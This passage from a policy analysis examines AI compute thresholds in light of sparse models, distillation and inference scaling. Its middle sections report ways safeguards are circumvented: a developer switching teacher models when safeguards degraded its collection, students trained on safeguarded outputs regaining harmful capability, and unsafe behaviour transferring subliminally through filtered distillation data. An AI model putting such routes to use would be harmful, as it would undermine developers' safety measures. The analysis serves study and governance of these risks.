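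The lower figure leaves out some computation. DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to train the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which together add less than 5%. The formula also omits the comparisons between tokens. But the model would reach the European threshold only if these omissions tripled the total.

The 671-billion-parameter dense model illustrates the formula, but it would probably also be more capable than DeepSeek-V3, so it can't show how much compute the sparse design saved. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released five months before DeepSeek-V3, is a better comparison. Meta's figure of 15.6 trillion training tokens puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek tested both models before post-training. On the Pile, a large collection of text, Llama needed 0.542 bits to predict each byte and DeepSeek-V3 needed 0.548, which is practically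 the same. DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the other tests, including competition mathematics, where it scored 61.6 against Llama's 49.0.

So two models that predict text about equally well are on opposite sides of the European threshold, and one used more than eleven times as much compute as the other. Sparsity may not explain all of this difference, because DeepSeek used different training data, with an increased share of mathematics and code, and ran the tests itself.

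### How much compute sparsity saves

Controlled experiments separate the design from the data, and the first large set suggested that sparsity would matter little for the biggest models. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, with six base sizes, up to 512 experts and three methods of routing. Routing helped at every size they tried. They found that the loss L depends on the active parameters N and the number of experts E roughly as

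log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d,

with an adjustment for very small and very large numbers of experts. In their fits c was positive, which means that extra experts help less as the model grows.

Clark and colleagues expressed the benefit as an effective parameter count, the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. A model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts matched a dense model of 55 million, an elevenfold gain. The gain disappeared at 937 billion active parameters with the best routing method and at about 85 billion with the other two. Interpolating between the elevenfold gain at 5 million and no gain at 937 billion gives only about a twofold gain at DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion.

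But they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, and warned that the cutoff would probably rise with more tokens. Tian and colleagues later argued that this restriction explains the result, because a sparse model does best with fewer active parameters and more text than a dense model with the same compute. At 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that the best amount is about 320 billion tokens for a sparse model and 180 billion for a dense one. If both get the same amount, the sparse model's training ends too early, and the comparison understates what it can do.

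In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, avoided the problem by fixing the compute instead of the data. They trained models with different shares of inactive experts and compared the best results at each level of compute. Sparser models always had a lower loss. The best of them stored more parameters in total but used fewer per token, which left compute for training on more text. The advantage did not shrink as compute increased. When memory limits the total number of parameters, though, more sparsity eventually makes the model worse because it does too little computation on each token.

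Neither study directly answers the question that matters most for a threshold, which is how much more compute a dense model would need to do as well. Tian and colleagues call this ratio efficiency leverage:

EL = C_dense / C_sparse, at equal loss.

They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, after first searching for good training settings and a good balance of model size and data. Using a smaller share of the experts for each token always helped in the range they tested, down to 0.8%. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts, each of about the best size, their formula gives a saving of 4.6 times at 10^20 FLOP, 7.2 times at 10^22 and 11.5 times at 10^24, so the saving grows by a factor of about 1.6 for every hundredfold increase in compute.

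They tested the middle figure with two new models trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse one, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion total parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. The dense one had 6.1 billion and took seven times the compute to train. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model averaged slightly higher across a wide range of benchmarks, at 45.5 against 44.0.

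The figure for 10^24 FLOP is much less certain, because the experiments behind the formula stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The formula predicts about a twelvefold saving for a model with DeepSeek-V3's design and compute, which is close to the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the two models also differ in other ways.

Two studies support the general pattern. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (August 2026) found that more sparsity lowered the achievable loss at all five compute budgets it examined, again with more total parameters and fewer active ones. Its formula predicted the losses of larger models, which were not used to fit it, to within half a percent. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that as the compute budget rises, a growing share should go to the experts rather than to attention. Since the experts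 hold the unused parameters, that would tend to widen the gap between total and active parameters in the largest models.

These savings are in FLOP, the unit the laws use. The savings in time or money are usually smaller, because the chips have to store all the experts and send tokens to one another.

Equal loss may not mean equal ability. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser and denser models with the same loss did equally well on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but the sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suspected that the sparser models did too little computation per token, and found that writing out intermediate reasoning helped sparse models more than dense ones.

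Other comparisons of sparse and dense models give mixed results. DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than Llama on RACE, a set of school reading tests, but higher on DROP, which also tests reading. Ling-mini-beta beat its dense counterpart on RACE but scored 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A regulator probably shouldn't assume that a sparse model has a general weakness that offsets its lower compute.

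### Which number of parameters?

A rule that refers to a model's number of parameters could now mean either the total or the active count, which can differ by a factor of 20 or more. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and about 104 billion active ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, links to a catalogue entry that lists Amazon's Ergo as having 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters.

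The table also shows how much training text each model would need to reach the European threshold, calculated first with the correct parameter count and then with the total.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, counting active | The same, counting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 236 billion | 21 billion | 79 trillion | 7.1 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
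| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 0.6 trillion |

Whether to count total or active parameters could matter for the EU AI Act's recital about models with at least a billion parameters. Ling-mini-beta has far more than a billion parameters in total, but just under a billion are active. Neither count describes its ability well, since it performs like a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters.

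A legislator could remove the ambiguity by specifying which count applies, but either choice has a problem. A threshold on total parameters would catch models that store many parameters but use very few of them for each token. A threshold on active parameters would treat Ling-mini-beta as if it were a seventh the size of the dense model whose performance it matches. No fixed ratio converts one count to the other, because models differ in the share of experts they use. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the French company Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B uses two of eight experts for each token, while Snowflake's Arctic uses two of 128. Clark and colleagues tried to create a common scale with their effective parameter count, but it depends on the routing method and the amount of training text.

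Post-training can also change a model's ability without changing how many parameters it stores or uses. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 without repeating the pretraining and kept the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that the model's score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from about 44 to 55.

A model's total parameter count helps a regulator judge who can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟. Even the smaller figure is far more than a single consumer graphics card can hold. This keeps the model off home computers, but companies, governments and anyone else who can rent a server can run it without much difficulty.

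### A shifted scale for compute

Sparsity causes fewer problems for training compute as a measure than for parameter counts. Training compute has one clear meaning as long as developers calculate it from active parameters. Sparse models also follow their own smooth scaling law, so among models with similar designs, the one trained with more compute will still usually have the lower loss.

If sparsity reduces the training compute that large models need by around tenfold, a sparse model at the European threshold performs about as well as a dense one at the American threshold. A tenfold reduction equals a little over two years of general progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. The two shouldn't be added together, because sparse designs are part of that progress.

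A regulator could correct for this by lowering the threshold, which would work fairly well if all developers used similar designs. But some models are dense and others very sparse, so any single threshold will treat them unequally. Llama 3.1 405B is over the European threshold, so the law presumes that it matches the most advanced models. DeepSeek-V3 is under the threshold, even though it did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's tests.

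Sparsity is also a clear exception to Heim and Koessler's expectation that developers who stay under a threshold end up with less capable models. Developers can convert an existing dense model into a sparse one, and the total training compute then depends on whether the dense model's training counts.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Companies seldom publish parameter counts for closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's own service, so most public evidence about large sparse models comes from open-weight ones. These are now close to the best closed models. Raschka measured how far each open-weight model lagged by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a progress index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure and Amazon Ergo 177 days.

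The lag reflects whole models, including their data and post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. The dense Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so its pretraining would have reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP only after about 160 trillion tokens, nearly eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Unless its post-training was enormous, it is probably below that threshold, although it scores as well as a closed model that was three months old. It is harder to guess whether it exceeds the European threshold, because that would take only about 16 trillion tokens.

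Open models may lag by more than three months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to the public tests, or that the questions end up in the training data.

Open models may lag the frontier by a little more in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that worry regulators most, than in general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tests for two recent open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

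A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. According to a 29 October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

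## Distillation from a stronger model

A developer can stay within a few months of the leading models by training its own model on text they generate. This is called distillation, and it trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. The student needs less training compute because the teacher's developer has already used compute to do much of the learning.

"Distillation" has a strict meaning and a loose one. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, traces the strict meaning to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which a student model learns to match its teacher's probabilities. People now mostly use the word for any training on a stronger model's outputs, which is better described as synthetic data, according to the article. The difference matters for regulation because strict distillation requires access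 to the teacher's internals, while anyone with a paid account can attempt the loose kind.

### Three forms of distillation

In ordinary pretraining, the model's only target is the token that comes next. If the text reads "She poured the tea into her cup", the loss at the last word is −log q(cup), where q(cup) is the probability the model gave to "cup". The text does not show that "mug" would have been nearly as good. A teacher might give 70% to "cup", 20% to "mug" and almost nothing to "bicycle". A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns from all these numbers.

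A model produces these probabilities by giving every token a in its vocabulary a score z_a, then applying a function called softmax, which makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the distillation loss for one token as

L = −τ² Σ_a p_a log q_a, where p = softmax(z_teacher / τ) and q = softmax(z_student / τ).

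The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Setting the temperature τ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so the less likely tokens count for more. The factor τ² keeps this flattening from shrinking the training signal. Developers can also mix this loss with the ordinary one.

A company can do this if it owns the teacher or has downloaded it. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models using a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI.

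The second form needs only the teacher's text. The developer collects the teacher's answers, often with the written reasoning that led to them, and can discard wrong answers before training. The student then learns to predict the text with the ordinary loss. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls this approach "black-box" because it works without access to the teacher's probabilities.

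In the third form, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher grades them. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the developer can use them to train the student on every token, for example by minimising Σ_a q_a log(q_a / p_a) at each point in the student's text. Otherwise the teacher gives each attempt an overall score, which the developer uses for reinforcement learning. This method corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. A student trained only to copy good answers may fail to recover from a bad step, because the teacher's text contains few of the student's typical errors.

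Fine-tuning is also distillation when a stronger model, rather than people, writes the training examples. Pruning and quantization also produce models that take fewer resources to run. Pruning deletes some of a trained model's parameters, and quantization stores them with less precision. Neither changes the compute used in the original training run, whereas a distilled student model has its own training run, which can use far less compute than the teacher's. Some developers combine the methods. Nvidia, for example, made its Minitron models by pruning a larger model and then using distillation from the unpruned original to recover lost performance.

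### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied when distillation is worthwhile. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, using only the probability-matching loss. In some experiments they varied the student's size and the amount of text while keeping the teacher fixed, and in others they varied the teacher while keeping the student fixed. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, with an error of about 1%, from the teacher's loss, the student's size and the number of tokens.

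The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Once the teacher became too strong for the student to imitate well, improving the teacher further made the student worse, a problem known as the capacity gap. Some students had a lower loss than their teachers. With enough text or compute, ordinary training always matched distillation.

Whether distillation wins before that point depends on which costs one counts. Let N_S and N_T be the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, D_S the tokens used for distillation and D_T the tokens used to train the teacher. Using the same approximation as C ≈ 6ND, the full cost is

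C ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T.

The first term is the compute used to train the student. The second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's training text to get the teacher's probabilities, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is more than three times as large.

Suppose a company distils a dense 70-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 15 trillion tokens, into an 8-billion-parameter student using 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10^24 and training the teacher took 6.3 × 10^24. The student's training is about 6% of the total. Epoch AI lists the same three uses of compute and notes that current policies typically count only the student's training.

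Busbridge and colleagues found that if the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a level of compute that rises with the size of the student. If the developer also has to train the teacher, and uses it for just one student, the student always ends up worse than a model of the same size trained directly with all the compute. A developer who has to supply the compute for both training and running the teacher also does best with one only slightly larger than the student, since larger teachers take more compute to run.

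So distillation mostly shifts compute from training the student to training the teacher. This isn't very reassuring, because developers don't usually train teachers only to distil them. A company trains a large model to sell, then distils it into cheaper versions. A competitor that distils the model pays only for access to it. In both cases, the company has already paid for the teacher's training.

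DistilBERT, an early example, shows how a student model's own training compute can understate the compute needed to produce it. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the compute. But its developers also built it from copies of half of BERT's layers, so it started with some of what BERT had learned in training.

The Apple study measured loss in fairly small models. Even the largest model, trained on the most text, would have taken less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a 250th of the European threshold. The study also covers only the first form of distillation. The most striking savings have come from the second, where the student copies written reasoning.

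### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek built it by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, then asked whether a smaller model would do better with the same reinforcement learning or by learning to imitate R1.

DeepSeek trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a dense base model with about 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. DeepSeek fine-tuned the other, without any reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1 and V3. Roughly 600,000 of these samples contained reasoning.

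| Test (% correct on the first attempt) | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distilled | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy scored higher on every test and came fairly close to its teacher in mathematics. DeepSeek concluded that small models can gain more from copying a strong model than from their own reinforcement learning, which needs a great deal of compute. It also concluded that going beyond the existing frontier would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

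The first part of that conclusion soon needed a qualification. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, which scored 79.5 on AIME 2024, practically level with R1. Reinforcement learning could evidently produce strong reasoning in a model this small, given enough compute. Distillation achieved most of that performance with much less compute.

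DeepSeek did not need much compute for the student. If each of the 800,000 samples had 5,000 tokens, which is an assumption, the training set had 4 billion tokens. One pass through it would take

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Alibaba had pretrained the base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Each pass of distillation therefore added about 0.02% to the model's training compute. Three passes over samples four times as long would still add less than 0.3%. A rule based on training compute treats the base model and the reasoning student as practically identical.

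Counting the teacher's compute as well as the student's would not have put this student over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so writing 4 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepSeek discarded many of R1's answers, but even ten times that amount is small compared with the compute used to train the teacher. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, at about a fifth of that. Student and teacher together come to about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

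Synthetic data takes more compute to produce when a developer uses it for pretraining. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that producing this text took compute equal to about 25% of that used for pretraining, though it regards phi-4 as a fairly extreme case.

*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) examined why distillation can work so well with a modest number of samples by comparing a distilled model with its base model and with models trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled model reasoned more flexibly. It used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions much more often, tried more than one approach to a problem, and kept track of its own progress. This suggests that the student learns how to work through problems more than it learns new facts, and that the base model already has much of the knowledge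 it needs.

Most leading developers now combine distillation with reinforcement learning, according to Hugging Face. Because it is hard to make a single model good at everything through reinforcement learning, they train several specialised models that way and distil them into one. (These are whole models, not the experts inside a sparse model.) The final model's own training run may then account for only a small part of the compute used to produce it, even though no outside company was involved.

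### Do dangerous capabilities transfer?

A student model could in principle learn to pass tests without learning much that would help an attacker, and early evidence pointed that way. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and found that the models picked up its confident style but not its accuracy. Human raters liked the results, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover well.

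That finding is out of date, because the students had at most 13 billion parameters and learned from at most 150 million tokens, a small fraction of what DeepSeek probably used for its 32-billion-parameter student. They were also trained mostly on finished answers, without long reasoning. Imitating style cannot by itself explain DeepSeek's results on competition mathematics problems, which have right answers.

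Missing knowledge is a more lasting limit. A few billion tokens of reasoning cannot convey everything a teacher learned from many trillions of tokens, and a small student has less room to store it. On the science test in the table, which depends on specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, the distilled student still scored more than nine points below R1. An attacker planning a biological weapon would probably run into this limit sooner than one writing malicious software, since software can be tested and corrected within minutes. But the limit matters less when the student is a very large model with broad pretraining, as most of the leading open-weight models are.

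A teacher's safeguards also limit the transfer of dangerous capabilities, but evidently don't stop it. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and often filter their outputs, so a student should see few examples of the most dangerous material. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that an open model trained only on a safeguarded model's harmless answers still closed about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model in one harmful capability, though answers on more distant subjects helped much less.

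Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, makes a broader claim based on the company's own research. It says a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over from one field to another. This is in some tension with the finding about distant subjects. Both could be true, since newer teachers reason far better and the recent campaigns collected far more data, but Anthropic published no measurements that would settle the question. The company also has a commercial interest in others taking distillation seriously.

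The same report says that before releasing GLM 5.3, the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, set out to collect data on cybersecurity in particular. It first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Zhipu evidently did not expect general reasoning data to be enough. GLM 5.3 does have real cyber ability, since it turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, but nobody outside Zhipu can tell how much of that ability came from distillation.

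Safeguards seem to transfer badly. Anthropic wrote in February that models built by unauthorised distillation were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September that safeguards do not transfer at all. A developer who collects useful answers has no reason to collect refusals, so the student model is trained on few examples of refusal. The developer may still add separate safeguards.

Distillation can pass on unsafe behaviour even when the training data has been filtered. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested students trained on filtered data from unsafe teachers. Unsafe behaviour still rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In a more realistic setting, where the student carried out actions over several turns, it rose by 20 points more than in a comparison group. The results varied a lot between training runs, and behaviour that appears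 only after a particular trigger did not transfer, possibly because the teacher had learned it weakly. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) likewise found that weakened safety can pass to a student through data that looks harmless, and advised particular care when the student and teacher share a base design.

A student's training compute does not reveal any of this, and inspecting its training data would not either if the effect survives filtering. The first of these studies recommends testing the behaviour of both teacher and student, and treating the student's origin as part of the evidence about its safety.

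One argument for compute thresholds is that somebody has to train the teacher first, and a dangerous ability will often appear there before it reaches a student. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps companies with less compute to catch up, and that they have a chance to overtake only if they have better algorithms and data of their own. If the teacher is above the threshold, regulators get some warning, though it may be short. But Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so even a leading teacher may be below the American threshold.

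### Unauthorised distillation in 2026

Most distillation is legal, and companies routinely do it with their own models. The dispute in 2026 is about companies that collect the outputs of competitors' models through paid access, against the terms of service.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have benefited more than its volume suggests, because it also used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning, the third form of distillation.

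By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns, and the numbers were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
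| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two, MiniMax and SenseTime. SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Several companies also used Claude to write practice tasks, check training data and judge their own models' answers. Using the teacher model for these parts of the research makes it hard to say where distillation ends.

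Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. Anyone who tested those services at the time could have been measuring Claude without knowing it.

Even the largest campaign would add little training compute. If Alibaba trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on all 151 million exchanges, at 5,000 tokens each, one pass would take about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 5% of the European threshold. The real figure is probably lower, because a single AI agent task can involve dozens of exchanges and a developer will discard many of those exchanges.

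It is much harder to say what the companies gained. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named six companies, including StepFun, which was not on Anthropic's list, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies said Moonshot had used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the basis of the best open-weight model in December. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the data.

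The advisory's evidence for calling distillation "core" is mainly the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak support, because a company can send millions of requests and learn little from them. The agencies' list of a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1 is also doubtful. Most of them, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek had released both models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until September 2025. These later models could only have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

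DeepSeek-V3 achieved similar results to Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute. If V3 learned from stronger models, sparsity explains less of that difference. Most deliberate distillation takes place during post-training, and the comparison used both models before that stage, so the effect was probably modest. The pretraining data may still have included some synthetic text.

Sceptics think outsiders exaggerate how much distillation matters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from June, accepts that data from frontier models is an excellent way to get a model started on reasoning, but argues that it is far from the main driver of progress at Chinese companies and that losing it would not greatly hamper them. DeepSeek's experiment is consistent with that view, since the company had to create R1 by reinforcement learning before it had anything to distil.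 However, companies kept collecting data on an enormous scale after they had strong reasoning models of their own, despite some legal and political risk, so they presumably thought the data was worth something. A convincing answer would require comparing two versions of the same large model, trained with and without the disputed data, and no company has published such a comparison.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations. In July, after American officials spoke of investigations and sanctions, it said the short intervals between the releases of leading American and Chinese models were a reason to doubt that the Chinese ones depended on distillation (Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)). That argument isn't very strong, because a short interval still leaves plenty of time to learn from a rival. When Anthropic released a new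 model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September the ministry called the accusations groundless but mostly defended distillation itself as a neutral and common technique that American companies also use on Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds.

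The American government has so far done less than it has threatened. In April it promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June the government was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The September advisory recommends that American companies detect suspicious use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data.

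Uren doubts that any of this will achieve much. The unofficial market that sells access to American models in China also serves students, programmers and hobbyists, so it would survive without AI companies as customers. It can also sell records of its customers' conversations. He thinks the export controls that briefly took Anthropic's two strongest models off the market in June would probably have worked, but only because they stopped everyone else from using the models too. None of these measures affects a student model that has already been trained. Once its developer has released the weights, anyone can keep running it, even if Anthropic closes every account that supplied the training data.

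## Inference-time reasoning and reinforcement learning

A student model trained on a teacher's written reasoning will write long reasoning of its own, which takes computation every time someone runs the model. This computation does not count toward the training total. The user decides how much of it to pay for, and can pay for more long after the developer has checked the model against a threshold.

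Discussions of reasoning models often confuse inference-time reasoning with reinforcement learning, partly because the two arrived together. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's scores on a hard mathematics test rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation on each question. The difference is basic to a compute threshold, because reinforcement learning happens before release, changes the model's parameters and is training compute, whereas longer reasoning, repeated attempts and work as an agent happen after release, don't change the parameters and are inference compute.

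### How reinforcement learning teaches reasoning

Developers start with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and the program gives attempt i a score r_i. The attempt's "advantage" is its score relative to the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − group average) / group standard deviation.

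The training algorithm then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs problems the model can already solve sometimes. Over thousands of steps, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, like checking its work and going back after a mistake. It usually also writes much longer responses.

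In reinforcement learning, generating an attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters, and training on it takes about 6N more. This stage used to take much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that it took about a fifth as much for R1-Zero. But *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, which would be around 10^26 FLOP. Whether a model exceeds a legal compute threshold can therefore depend on how the law counts reinforcement learning.

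### How inference raises performance

A model passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. If it writes down intermediate steps, the result of one pass becomes part of the input to the next, so a problem that needs fifty steps can have fifty passes or more. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts and a person or program picks the best.

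The arithmetic of parallel scaling is simple if the attempts are independent. When one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries. If it succeeds once in a hundred, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in a thousand. But the user has to recognise the successful attempt. That's easy for an attack on software, which either works or doesn't, and hard for a proposed change to a virus, which someone would have to test in a laboratory. Taking the most common answer avoids the need to check, but only helps if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

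Agents combine the two kinds of scaling. An agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, so a failed attempt also provides information. Reinforcement learning makes this process more productive, since a model without it tends to lose track of a long task.

Ord gives an older example in which inference alone makes a large difference. AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017. Its trained network played at 3,055 points on the Elo scale, which is professional strength, when it chose moves without any search. The same network reached 5,185 points when it also searched through possible continuations. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. The earlier version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739.

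DeepMind built the network by repeatedly training it to predict the moves that its own search had found, so inference became part of training. Language model developers do something similar when they use a reasoning model to write training data for its successor, and Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to help make o3. Inference computation used in this way belongs in the training total. Ord thought that repeating the cycle many times might produce very rapid progress in language models too, but noted in October 2025 that no company had yet made it work.

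### How much training can inference replace?

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several ways of trading off training compute against inference compute. According to Ord's summary of the evidence, using ten times the inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, but the gains often level off after inference compute has increased by a few factors of ten.

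A 2024 experiment by Snell and colleagues found that the benefit of extra inference compute depends on how hard the problem is. They gave a small version of Google's PaLM 2 extra inference compute on competition mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times as large, at equal total compute. The small model did better on problems it already solved some of the time. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, which the small model almost never solved.

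An earlier version of Ord's paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns the estimate into a rule of thumb:

effective factors of ten = factors of ten in pretraining + 0.7 × factors of ten in inference.

By this rule, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs about 27 times as much inference as one trained with 10^26 to perform equally well, or between 10 and 100 times as much across the full range of the estimate. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. This slightly overstates the gain, since the rule gives 6 × 10^26, and it assumes that the model keeps improving over the whole 10,000-fold increase in inference.

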